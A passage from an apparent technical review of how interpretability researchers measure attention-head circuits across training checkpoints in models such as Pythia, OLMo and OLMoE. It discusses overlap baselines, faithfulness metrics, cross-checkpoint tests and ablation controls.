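| 2 | 0.33 | 0.36% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.003% |

The average overlap would be 0.017, about a twentieth of the real one. An overlap at least as high as the real one would occur in about one in 550 draws for OLMoE and about one in 85 for OLMo.

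This comparison favors the early list, because induction heads are not equally likely to form everywhere in the model. The four Pythia heads that Xu names as members of the early or final circuit are all in layers 4 to 7, which contain 32 heads. If both circuits could include only heads from those layers, random sets of five and three would share at least two heads about once in 18 draws instead of once in 275, and the average overlap would be 0.07. Choosing the layers after seeing the results exaggerates the effect, but the calculation still shows how much the odds depend on which heads could plausibly have become induction heads.

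An overlap above chance shows that some of the early heads lasted. To test whether membership changed, a researcher also needs to know the overlap she would get from an unchanged model. She could measure this by applying the screen to the same weights several times, with different random sequences, and comparing the lists. If the lists always matched, an overlap of 0.33 between checkpoints would have to come from a change in the model. Xu used the same random seed for the test sequences and did not report such a comparison.

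*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives some idea of how much the measurement itself can matter. Li and Subramani searched for circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks, using EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which changes how gradients pass back through the model. They then compared circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks.

| Circuits compared | Average Jaccard overlap |
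|---|---|
| Same model and task, EAP-IG and RelP | 0.23 |
| Same model, different tasks, EAP-IG only | 0.56 |

The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for one task in one model overlapped less than Xu's formation and final circuits, which are separated by almost an entire training run. A researcher who used EAP-IG at an early checkpoint and RelP at the last one could find an overlap of 0.23 even if the model hadn't changed. This doesn't explain Xu's result, because Xu used the same screen throughout. But if an early circuit from one study differs from a late circuit from another, researchers can't attribute the difference to training.

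A high overlap can be misleading. The overlap of 0.56 comes from tasks as different as adding two numbers and answering science questions, so it can't mean that the model solves them in the same way. Li and Subramani attribute it to MLP blocks, which EAP-IG tends to select whatever the task. These blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of the circuits in the two Gemma 2 models.

This affects how to read the Pythia results of Tigges and colleagues, whose circuits also come from EAP-IG and include MLP blocks. If the same blocks appear in every circuit, the overlap between checkpoints will be high even if most of the attention heads change. The 0.56 figure comes from other models and a different rule for choosing components, so it can't serve as an exact baseline for Pythia. Reporting the overlap of attention heads separately would remove the effect of the shared MLP blocks. Xu's induction circuits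 contain only heads, so MLP blocks can't have raised their overlap.

### How much of the turnover is threshold noise

When Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100, the overlap between the formation and final circuits stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 in all three models. The two circuits therefore differ at every threshold in that range, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The overlap can change a lot when a single head crosses the threshold of 50. In Pythia, L5·H7 fell from 164 to about 50, and Xu counts it as lost. If it had finished slightly above 50, the final circuit would have four heads, three of them from the formation circuit. The overlap would be 0.5 instead of 0.33, and retention would be 60 percent instead of 40. In OLMo, L12·H8 finished at 56. If it had finished slightly below 50, the final circuit would have two heads and the overlap would also be 0.5.

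Differences of this size can occur without a change of role. The selectivity of Pythia's strongest induction head, L4·H4, ranged from 148 to 182 across the four checkpoints from 6.3 billion tokens on, a spread of more than 20 percent. A head at 56 could easily be below 50 at a nearby checkpoint. But such variation can't explain a fall from 165 to 3 or from 156 to 1. The selectivity of every head in the table above rose or fell by a factor of about three or more, so each head's attention changed, even where its membership is debatable.

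A second threshold would reduce the noise. For example, a head might join the circuit only when its selectivity rises above 60 and leave only when it falls below 40. A head that drifts between 49 and 51 would never change status. Under this rule, L5·H7 would still belong to Pythia's final circuit, L12·H8 would not yet have joined OLMo's, and the two strongest early heads in OLMoE would still count as lost.

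Averaging over many inputs adds another source of noise to circuits found by attribution. In OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani found that circuits for individual inputs had less in common later in training. This could move components in or out of the averaged circuit even if each remained useful for some inputs.

### One training run per model

If the three models that Xu studied were retrained with another random seed, different heads would probably become induction heads, and different ones might later lose the pattern. Xu saw such differences across six runs of the 51-million-parameter model, and so makes no claim about what happens to any particular head in the larger models.

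Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads across independently initialised runs of the same design. Heads in the middle layers were the least consistent across runs, and the differences were greater in deeper models. In the deeper layers, the less consistent heads also tended to matter more to the model. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made heads considerably more consistent. Bali and colleagues measured differences between runs, not changes within one, so their results don't show how much a circuit's membership changes during training. But they do show that a head's position, such as layer 7, head 15, is a poor basis for comparing runs. Researchers can instead compare what share of the early heads each run keeps, and for how long.

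The best evidence that turnover occurs in more than one run comes from Yao and colleagues, who included ten Pythia 410M models with different random seeds. None of the models they examined had the same three leading agreement heads at step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, as at the end of training. One new head among the three would be enough to produce this result, so it shows that some change is common, but not that most of the heads are replaced. It also covers only agreement heads. Nobody has yet repeated the induction screen across several seeds of a billion-parameter model, so the 40 percent retention figure for Pythia and OLMoE comes from only two training runs, with five early heads in each.

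## Faithfulness at each checkpoint

A researcher has to run the circuit at each checkpoint and measure how faithfully it reproduces the model's behaviour. Comparing lists of components isn't enough, because a circuit's components can change a great deal without making it less faithful, and its faithfulness can fall even when the components stay the same.

### The normalised score

Researchers usually express faithfulness as a share of the full model's performance. A fully corrupted model rarely scores exactly zero, so the usual formula subtracts its score first:

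faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric for the task, such as the logit difference. M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component corrupted. A circuit that does no better than the fully corrupted model scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

Subtracting the fully corrupted model's score matters on IOI, where that model gives the answer to the corrupted sentence. If the full model's logit difference is 4, the fully corrupted model's is about −4. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.4 then has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 4) / 8, or 80 percent. Without the subtraction, or with an ablation that leaves a score of 0, the same logit difference gives 60 percent. An 80 percent threshold can therefore be stricter in some studies than in others.

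The formula becomes unstable when the model can barely do the task, as in this invented example.

| | Late checkpoint | Early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.00 | 0.06 |
| Everything corrupted | −4.00 | −0.04 |
| Circuit | 2.40 | 0.04 |
| Faithfulness | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness if the circuit's score is 0.1 higher | 0.81 | 1.80 |
| Faithfulness if the circuit's score is 0.1 lower | 0.79 | −0.20 |

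Errors of this size are realistic. Tigges and colleagues used 70 sentences for IOI. If the logit difference varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 1, its average over 70 sentences has a standard error of 0.12, which is more than the early model's advantage over the corrupted one. Testing the circuit and the model on the same sentences cancels only some of this error. If the model does no better than its corrupted version, the denominator is zero and faithfulness is undefined. This supports Tigges and colleagues' judgement that circuits from such checkpoints are generally not meaningful.

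Faithfulness ratios far above 1 also occur in fully trained models. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest the wrong structure. The opening "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if the politician signed the bill, or with "was" if "the bill" begins a new clause. Their circuits consist of features, which are directions in the model's activations that a second network (a sparse autoencoder) has learned to separate. In Pythia-70m, the circuit for this construction has 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48. A circuit for sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song" has 155 features but a faithfulness of only 0.20.

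Hanna and Mueller think that the first circuit probably leaves out many important features that favour the garden-path reading and would have offset the others. When they lowered the threshold for including features, faithfulness moved towards 1, which supports this explanation. But it moved slowly and sometimes in the wrong direction, and getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features. A search that relies on faithfulness always improving with circuit size could therefore give wrong results here.

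The way Hanna and Mueller average may also contribute. They compute the ratio for each sentence and then take the mean, so a sentence with a tiny denominator can dominate. Suppose three sentences have numerators of 3.2, 3.2 and 1, and denominators of 4, 4 and 0.1. The ratios are 0.8, 0.8 and 10, with a mean of 3.9, but dividing the summed numerators by the summed denominators gives 0.91. Hanna and Mueller had only 24 sentences for each construction, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect. Small denominators would be common early in training, so averaging before dividing is safer.

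A rule that accepts any circuit above 80 percent would accept one at 348 percent. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, use a formula that counts overshooting as an error:

faithfulness = 1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)

F is the performance score. A circuit with 3.48 times the full model's score, F(M), would get −1.48 and fail. However, this formula doesn't subtract the corrupted score, and it is just as unstable when F(M) is close to zero.

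### Fixed faithfulness or fixed size

Tigges and colleagues use an 80 percent target that holds faithfulness roughly constant by design, so a flat faithfulness curve would give no information about training. Any change in the model has to appear in the circuit's size or membership instead. They found that circuit size fluctuated with no clear pattern by model or task.

A change in a circuit's size is hard to interpret. If a circuit grows from 40 components to 60, the model may have spread the same computation over more components, learned something new, or developed more components that make the right answer less likely, in which case the circuit needs more helpful ones to reach 80 percent.

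Other researchers fix the circuit's size and let faithfulness vary. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) keep the same number of edges at every checkpoint, chosen so that the circuit achieves more than 70 percent of the model's performance. For GPT-2 small, they keep 8,000 edges, about a quarter of the total. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) keep 1,000 edges before and after further training that turns a model that writes left to right into one that fills in masked words in any order.

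| Study | What stays fixed | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | minimum of 80% of the model's performance | size and membership |
| Ou and colleagues | number of edges | membership and performance |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | 5% of edges | membership and faithfulness |
| Kong and colleagues | 1,000 edges | membership and faithfulness |

Fixing the size prevents a growing circuit from lowering the overlap, but 1,000 edges might capture most of the mechanism in one model and only a small part of it in another. So Kong and colleagues describe their subgraphs as summaries of the most important edges, not as complete circuits. The overlap between the Qwen2.5-7B model and its converted version was 0.19 on IOI but only 0.008 on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The highest-ranked edges therefore changed much more on Countdown, but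 the overlap doesn't measure how much of either model's performance those edges explain.

Kong and colleagues also had to compare models that often failed the task. On Countdown, the original model was right 24 percent of the time and the converted one 48 percent, so they analysed only the problems that both solved, about 20 percent of the total. A researcher could do the same with two checkpoints. This would remove many sentences with tiny or negative scores, but the result would describe only sentences that both checkpoints got right. On a task with two plausible answers, such as IOI, even a checkpoint that had learned nothing would choose correctly about half the time, so many of the selected sentences could be ones that a checkpoint got right by chance.

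### Different circuits with equal faithfulness

Two circuits can be equally faithful without sharing any components if the model has a backup path that can do the whole task. Low overlap is possible even without backups. Suppose component X provides 60 percent of the model's performance and eight others provide 5 percent each, and that these contributions add up. X and any four of the others reach 80 percent. Two such circuits that share only X have a Jaccard overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. They must share something, because two circuits that each account for 80 percent must have components worth at least 60 percent in common. If two circuits with no shared components both reach 80 percent, the model must have duplicate paths, or the circuits must omit components that lower performance.

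A tiny change in the edge scores between checkpoints could make a search switch from one of these circuits to the other. The low overlap would then look like turnover even if the model had hardly changed.

### Running a circuit in another checkpoint

A researcher can separate these explanations by taking the list of components from one checkpoint and running those components with another checkpoint's weights. Three combinations of component list and weights are useful.

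| Test | Circuit from | Run in | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-checkpoint | checkpoint t | model at t | the circuit reproduces the model it came from |
| Backward | last checkpoint | model at t | the final components could already do the task at t |
| Forward | checkpoint t | final model | the early components can still do the task at the end |

The scores for the full model and the fully corrupted model must also come from the checkpoint where the circuit runs. Otherwise a circuit could look worse just because the model around it was weaker.

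In the two invented histories below, the early and final circuits have the same low overlap.

| Faithfulness | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Early circuit in early model | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Final circuit in early model | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Early circuit in final model | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Final circuit in final model | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In history A, either list works at either checkpoint, so we can learn little about training from the difference between them. In history B, each list works only in the model it came from, so the model has changed which components it uses. If the backward score were high and the forward score low, the final components would have been able to do the task all along, while some of the early ones would have lost the ability.

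Ou and colleagues ran both cross-checkpoint tests during continual pretraining, in which developers train a finished model on new text. The text gave the birth date, city, major, university and employer of fictional people. At each checkpoint, they found a circuit for recalling these facts. As training went on, importance became concentrated in fewer of the circuit's edges, quickly at first and then more slowly. In GPT-2 small, the slowdown came at epoch 7, the seventh pass through the data. They call the period before the slowdown formation and the period after it optimization.

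They then took four circuits from GPT-2 small, one each from the first checkpoint, just before the slowdown, just after it, and the last checkpoint. They ran each circuit's edges in the model at every checkpoint and measured Hit@10, the share of test facts for which the first token of the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens. Scores for all four circuits stayed level during formation and rose during optimization. By the end, the two later circuits scored on average 54 percent better than the two earlier ones.

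In the backward test, the final circuit did not improve during formation, although it contained every edge that the researchers would later select. Its components still had to learn what to compute, so a circuit with full recall may still do the task poorly. In the forward test, the early circuits did worse in the final model than later circuits of the same size, so it also matters which edges a circuit contains.

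It is less clear how much of the early circuits' improvement comes from a lasting mechanism. Even the circuit from the first checkpoint improved, although the model had not yet learned the new facts at that point. Any circuit with a quarter of the model's edges might improve, and Ou and colleagues don't compare theirs with a random circuit of the same size. Hit@10 also measures performance rather than faithfulness, because they don't divide it by the full model's score. They describe the standalone test as a measure of completeness, but it can't detect a backup missing from the circuit.

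Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of maths problem and tested circuits from 11 checkpoints, running each circuit in the checkpoint it came from. Before fine-tuning, the model answered between 16 and 40 percent of the problems correctly, yet faithfulness was already 77.5 percent for addition and subtraction and above 80 percent for most other tasks. Faithfulness stayed high as accuracy rose. High faithfulness at a checkpoint doesn't mean that the model has learned the task, because a circuit can reproduce the model's wrong answers.

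The metric helps explain why their scores stayed stable when accuracy was low. They used KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when the two are identical. (F can't be the divergence from the full model's own output, since F(M) would then be 0, so they must use another reference, perhaps the corrupted run.) Changing "7 + 12" to "7 − 12" can change a model's predictions a lot even if it gets both answers wrong, so the denominator can be large even when the model has no preference for the right answer.

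They also checked whether the search returned consistent circuits by altering between 10 and 90 percent of the problems, searching again and comparing the edges. The circuits from the pretrained model changed much less than those from a model with random weights. The same check would be useful early in pretraining, because a circuit that changes completely when the sentences change slightly is probably noise. Consistency shows only that the search detects something regular in the model, which may not be a mechanism for getting the right answer.

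Comparable cross-checkpoint results for pretraining from scratch are hard to find. In the Pythia study, Tigges and colleagues report whether each circuit passes at its own checkpoint. Those results can't show whether the lists found at different checkpoints are interchangeable, as in history A, or reflect a change in the mechanism, as in history B.

The closest evidence concerns directions in a layer's activations rather than circuits. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) studied eight checkpoints from each of seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B. They split a layer's activations into many candidate directions, rebuilt the activations from a selected subset, and ran the rest of the model on the result. When they selected directions to preserve the same checkpoint's predictions, they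 typically kept 6.6 percent of the candidates by weight and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

In a kind of forward test, Bernas and colleagues trained a map that translates an earlier checkpoint's directions into the final model's. They kept 28.6 percent of the candidates and lost 2.7 percentage points. Much of the information the final model needs can therefore be recovered from earlier checkpoints, but the trained map may account for some of that recovery. The trend over training also depended on how they split the activations. With two methods, the error was lower at the last checkpoint than at the earliest in all seven models, but it was higher in five models with one of the other methods and in six with the other. They don't set a threshold for sufficiency or estimate when a model first reaches one, so their results can't show when a circuit becomes complete.

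### How the metric changes the score

The same circuit can pass or fail the 80 percent test depending on the metric. Suppose a model has only three options for the next word on IOI, with these logits.

| Next word | Full model | Circuit | Everything corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary (right) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| John (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| the | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The circuit gets both names exactly right but makes "the" too likely. Converting the logits to probabilities gives the following scores.

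| Metric | Full model | Circuit | Everything corrupted | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, Mary minus John | 4 | 4 | −4 | 100% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.46 | 2.83 | 84% |
| Probability difference, Mary minus John | 0.71 | 0.26 | −0.71 | 69% |
| Accuracy, most likely word is Mary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The word "the" doesn't affect the logit difference, which compares only the two names. The probability difference falls because "the" takes probability away from Mary. KL divergence reflects errors on every word, whether or not they affect the task, while accuracy depends only on which word has the highest probability. The circuit would get a perfect Hit@10 score, since there are only three words.

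Tigges and colleagues use the logit difference for IOI and for choosing pronouns. They prefer it because it may be better at detecting components that push against the right answer. They use probabilities for subject-verb agreement and for completing years, where several answers can be right. If a war began in 1732, for example, they add up the probabilities of the endings 33 to 99 and subtract those of 00 to 32. Their threshold is 80 percent for every task, but these thresholds are not equivalent because the metrics differ.

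Hanna and Mueller select features by their effect on a difference in probabilities, but measure the circuit's faithfulness with a difference in logits. A feature that barely changes the probabilities may still change the logits a lot, so the selection step may leave out features that affect the measured faithfulness.

The choice of metric can also create a trend over training. For example, a task might have two possible answers and a circuit whose logit difference is always half the full model's, while the fully corrupted model's logit difference equals the full model's with the opposite sign.

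| Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness by logits | Faithfulness by probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 4 | 75% | 98% |

The circuit is equally faithful at both checkpoints when measured by logits, but it seems to become almost perfect when measured by probabilities, because an answer that is already very likely can't gain much more probability. The same effect could make circuits found in a search with an 80 percent target shrink late in training, even though the circuit's share of the logit difference had not changed.

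KL divergence can mislead in the opposite direction. Early in training, a model may make nearly the same predictions for every sentence. Corrupting everything then changes little, so even an empty circuit has a divergence close to 0 and looks faithful. Dividing by the fully corrupted model's divergence corrects for this, but the denominator is again tiny. In the three Pythia models that Bernas and colleagues studied, keeping only a selection of directions disturbed the predictions more at later checkpoints, perhaps partly because the early predictions were easier to preserve.

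### Ghost heads

Which heads seem important also depends on whether the metric considers only the top answer or the whole distribution. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026), listed at ICML, follows OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning, and compares two versions of activation patching on maths problems. Greedy patching measures whether a head restores the right top answer, while distributional patching measures its effect on the probabilities of all possible answers. The two agree on most components, but some heads, which the paper calls ghost heads, have a large effect by the greedy measure and almost none by the distributional one.

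Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 0.301 and the right one 0.300, and patching a head swaps the two values. Greedy patching gives the head full credit because the right answer is now on top, although the distribution has hardly changed. Another head might have a much larger effect, raising the right answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.25, but get no credit because the wrong answer is still ahead.

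Near ties may be common in partly trained models, which can often produce the right answer without reliably ranking it first. In OLMo-3-7B, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 attempts levelled off during pretraining, while the share answered correctly on the first attempt was still much lower. If each attempt at a problem has a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right. A circuit could therefore preserve the model's ability to find the answer but fail a test based on the first attempt.

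The number of ghost heads peaked when the training objective changed and fell again within each phase. During mid-training, the effects became concentrated in a few heads on which both measures agreed. Reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy without bringing ghost heads back, which is an exception to this pattern unless the pattern applies only to changes between earlier stages. The paper reports the same disagreement between the two measures in three model families.

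Ghost heads could look like turnover if a researcher chooses a circuit's heads by their effect on the top answer. They would join the circuit at the start of a new training phase and leave later, despite having little effect on the model's output probabilities at either time. Measuring both effects at every checkpoint would show which of these arrivals and departures also changed the probabilities.

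## Ablation tests of heads that join or leave

A head that drops off a list of induction heads has lost an attention pattern, but it may still help the model perform induction. To find out, a researcher has to remove the head and see whether the model gets worse at induction. She also needs a baseline, because removing almost any part of a model can do some harm.

### Necessity and matched controls

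Li and Subramani build the comparison into their definition of necessity. They remove the circuit S, then separately remove a random set R of the same size from the rest of the model, and compute

necessity = (accuracy without R − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the full model.

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, 30 percent without the circuit and 75 percent without the random set. The necessity is (75 − 30) / 90, or 0.5. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points, but the measure subtracts the 15 points lost by removing the random set.

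The formula doesn't show how much random sets differ from one another. Xu therefore removes several random sets and computes a z-score:

z = (d − average of the controls) / standard deviation of the controls,

where d is the change in accuracy from removing the heads under test. For one OLMoE head, d is −3.2 points, while the random controls average −0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.48. That gives a z-score of about −5.6, so the head matters far more than a typical random one. A z-score near zero or above it gives no sign that the heads contribute.

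The control needs the same number of heads from the same layers, since removing more heads usually does more damage and some layers are more fragile than others. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from OLMo 1B, which had to continue sequences such as the days of the week. Removing five heads chosen for this task lowered performance by 80.5 points, but all five were in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. A control drawn from the whole model would have contained few first-layer heads and made the chosen five seem much more specific to the task than they are.

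Li and Subramani match their controls by number and type of component but not by layer. Matching by type isn't always possible. Their circuit for addition in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two to remove as a control.

An ablation can also miss its target if it zeroes outputs at the wrong point. An attention module multiplies its heads' outputs by a matrix that mixes them, then adds the result to the residual stream. Zeroing part of that result removes a bit of every head instead of all of one. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing before and after the mixing on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Xu zeroes the outputs before they are mixed, which avoids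 this error.

### What happened to the departed heads

Xu removed the heads that had lost the induction pattern, both at the checkpoint where the circuit formed and at the end of training. The table gives the change in accuracy on the synthetic induction task, in percentage points. The z-scores are only for the final checkpoint and are based on four to eight random controls from the same layers.

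| Heads removed | Main pattern at the end | Change at formation | Change at the end | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three departed heads | attention sink | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B, final circuit | induction | not reported | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE, all departed heads | mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 | below 0 |
| OLMoE, L6·H1 alone | duplicate-token | not reported | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE, L10·H2 alone | attention sink | not reported | −0.3 | −1.1 |
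| OLMoE, heads that joined late | induction | −1.7 | −4.3 | below 0 |
| OLMoE, L3·H15 alone | duplicate-token | not reported | −3.2 | −5.6 |

Pythia's three departed heads mattered at formation, but by the end of training, when all three were sinks, removing them made no measurable difference.

In OLMoE, the effect of removing a head depended on what it had become. L6·H1 became a duplicate-token head, with 226 times the baseline attention to the earlier copy of the current token, and removing it still lowers the score by 3.1 points. L10·H2 became a sink, and removing it has no measurable effect. Both heads belong to the same model, so architecture and training data can't explain this difference.

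The evidence is weaker than the table may suggest. L7·H15, the strongest of OLMoE's early induction heads, also became a duplicate-token head, but Xu gives no separate result for it. L10·H2 has no separate result at formation, so it may never have contributed much. For the two OLMoE groups, a z-score "below 0" means only that removing them did more harm than the average control.

L3·H15 was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint Xu examined and never showed the induction pattern, yet removing it lowers accuracy by 3.2 points. The losses from removing L3·H15 and L6·H1 separately add up to 6.3 points, more than the 4 to 5 percent of sequences the whole model gets right, so some right answers must depend on both heads.

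Xu explains this by saying that a duplicate-token head finds the earlier A in the sequence A B … A, which is a step in induction. That is plausible, but the standard two-head account doesn't require this step, and removing a head doesn't show how it contributes. A more specific test would remove L3·H15's output from the induction heads' input while leaving it available to the rest of the model.

### Temporary heads and missing heads

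Xu concludes that the selectivity screen errs in both directions. At an early checkpoint it includes heads that will later drop out, and at any checkpoint it omits heads that contribute to induction through a different attention pattern.

L3·H15 is good evidence of an omission. Including temporary heads, however, is a mistake only if the goal is to predict the final circuit. When Pythia's circuit formed, ablating the three heads that later left it lowered the score by 10.2 points, so a researcher who listed them was right about the model at that time, and the circuit changed when they stopped contributing.

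In OLMoE, the list of member heads changed more than the circuit did. If L6·H1 still counts as a member, the circuit kept three of its five early heads instead of two, and the Jaccard overlap between the circuit at formation and at the end of training rises from 0.29 to 0.43. If L7·H15 also still contributes, the overlap is 0.57.

### Testing a task the model mostly fails

The model's accuracy on the synthetic task is only 4 or 5% at the end of training, so ablating a head or group of heads can lower it by at most 4 or 5 points. The results therefore depend on small numbers of answers. With 2,000 test sequences, the 3.1-point drop from ablating L6·H1 is 62 answers, and the 0.3-point drop from ablating L10·H2 is six.

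Pythia must have been more accurate at formation than at the end of training. Removing the three heads at formation lowered its accuracy by 10.2 points, so the full model got at least 10.2 percent right at that checkpoint, compared with about 4 percent at the end. Accuracy on this task therefore fell by more than half, although Xu describes the induction ability as stable over training. This makes raw point losses from the two checkpoints hard to compare. OLMoE's loss of 3.1 points at the end is between 62 and 78 percent of its right answers, which may be a larger share than the 10.3 points it lost at formation. Dividing each loss by the full model's accuracy at that checkpoint, as Li and Subramani do, would put both on the same scale.

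The z-scores are also weaker evidence than they look because there are so few controls. If the effects are normally distributed, a z-score of 5.5 or more in either direction would arise by chance about once in 60 tests with four controls, and about once in 800 with eight. That is still reasonable evidence for L6·H1, but a true distance of 5.5 standard deviations would be far rarer. OLMoE has 16 heads in each layer, so a researcher testing one head could use the other 15 as controls.

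*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* uses a stricter design. It selects heads on one set of examples, tests them on another, and compares them with 1,000 random draws. It also measures the log-probability of the right answer, which can fall even when the model's top answer stays the same.

Accuracy can miss large effects of this kind. When Xu removed a group of S-inhibition heads from OLMoE, accuracy on IOI barely changed, but the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from 3.95 logits to 0.95. The heads that became sinks might similarly affect how strongly the model favours the induction answer, and accuracy alone can't rule that out.

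### Heads with backups

A head can also look inert because another head does the same job, as in an OR gate. Xu gives an example from the 51-million-parameter model that retrieves a code word from a story.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84.3% | |
| L0·H3 | 83.1% | 1.2 |
| L0·H6 | 80.7% | 3.6 |
| L0·H14 | 77.2% | 7.1 |
| L0·H15 | 59.6% | 24.7 |
| all four | 15.1% | 69.2 |

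The losses from ablating each of the four heads separately add up to 36.6 points, about half the loss from ablating all four together. A researcher who tested L0·H3 alone might have dropped it from the circuit.

Xu removed the three heads that left Pythia's circuit together, so the result can't be explained by those heads compensating for one another. But the heads in the final circuit might compensate for them. This could be tested by removing the final circuit first and then the three departed heads as well. Accuracy is of little use for this test, because removing the final circuit already eliminates 3.8 of the model's 4 or 5 points.

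*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knocked out one whole attention layer, another compensated by having a larger effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures such compensation for single heads. It starts from a head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to the right answer's score without going through later components. If a head adds 0.5 logits directly but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Measuring the direct effect of L10·H2 would help show whether it still writes anything useful for induction.

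Such a gap doesn't always mean that a backup has taken over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some later heads counteract a component's signal in the intact model. Removing the component reduces this counteraction, so the score falls by less than expected. On IOI, all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed rule were of this kind.

### Zero and mean ablation

Xu zeroed the departed heads' outputs. Replacing them with their averages might have given different results, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains why by splitting a head's output into two parts:

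output on input x = average output + deviation on x.

Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its deviation from that average, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. For example, suppose a head outputs 9 on half of its inputs and 11 on the other half. Mean ablation replaces both values with 10, which changes each by 1, but zero ablation changes them by 9 and 11. If later layers rely on a value of about 10 always being there, zeroing the head could do serious harm even though it carries little information about the text.

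In Xu's tests, zeroing Pythia's three sinks removed both their average output and their deviations from it, and accuracy didn't fall. Unless the two effects cancelled, mean ablation shouldn't lower accuracy either. The result could differ for L6·H1 and L3·H15. Their three-point losses could come from losing information about repeated tokens, as Xu's explanation requires, or from losing a constant that later layers depend on. Repeating the test with mean ablation would help separate these possibilities.

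In other studies, zero and mean ablation sometimes agree and sometimes differ. Li and Subramani removed whole circuits of heads and MLP blocks and found that the accuracy losses under the two methods were closely correlated (r = 0.97). Average necessity for circuits found by EAP-IG was 0.56 with zero ablation and 0.59 with mean ablation. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which studies models that edit strings, the methods agreed closely for operations on two strings but not for operations on one. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation, and warns that a high score may reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

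Mean ablation hardly distinguished between two groups of heads in preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, where ablating either group lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50. Agreement on whole circuits also doesn't guarantee agreement on a single head, which the OLMoE results depend on.

### When attention pattern and causal role differ

Attention patterns can also mislead about heads that have not left the circuit. In the study of composed tasks, Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on IOI, on completing a year so that it comes after a given one, on continuing sequences, and on variable binding, where the model reads where two people live and then has to name the city for one of them. For each task, Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the loss with the loss from doing the same to ten random sets of heads in the same layers.

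The table shows the results for two groups of heads on IOI. The z-scores follow from the reported averages and standard deviations.

| Heads removed | Model | Change in accuracy | Change with random heads | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five name movers | Pythia 1B | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | +1.1 |
| | OLMo 1B | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.8 |
| | OLMoE | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | −3.4 |
| Five S-inhibition heads | Pythia 1B | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −3.9 |
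| | OLMo 1B | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −2.7 |
| | OLMoE | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 | +0.9 |

Pythia's five name movers fit the attention pattern well. The strongest attends to the right name 20 times as much as to the wrong one. But removing all five raised accuracy by 7 points. This gain is close enough to the results of the random controls to be chance, so the test gives no sign that these heads help with the task and doesn't show that they harm it.

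Xu calls the name movers correlates because they show the expected pattern without causing the right answer. On this account, previous-token heads in earlier layers have already determined the answer, and removing those heads lowers the score by 82 points. But Xu also found that removing the name movers and the S-inhibition heads together lowered the score by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone. The name movers may therefore act as a backup that matters only when the S-inhibition heads are gone. A random control for the combined set would make this clearer.

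Attention patterns were even more misleading for variable binding in Pythia. Removing the five heads that attended most to the right city raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent, and removing any one of them alone raised it by at least 13 points. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks, and Xu suggests that their output competed with the useful computation. When Xu excluded sinks and chose five other heads, removing those lowered accuracy by 16 points.

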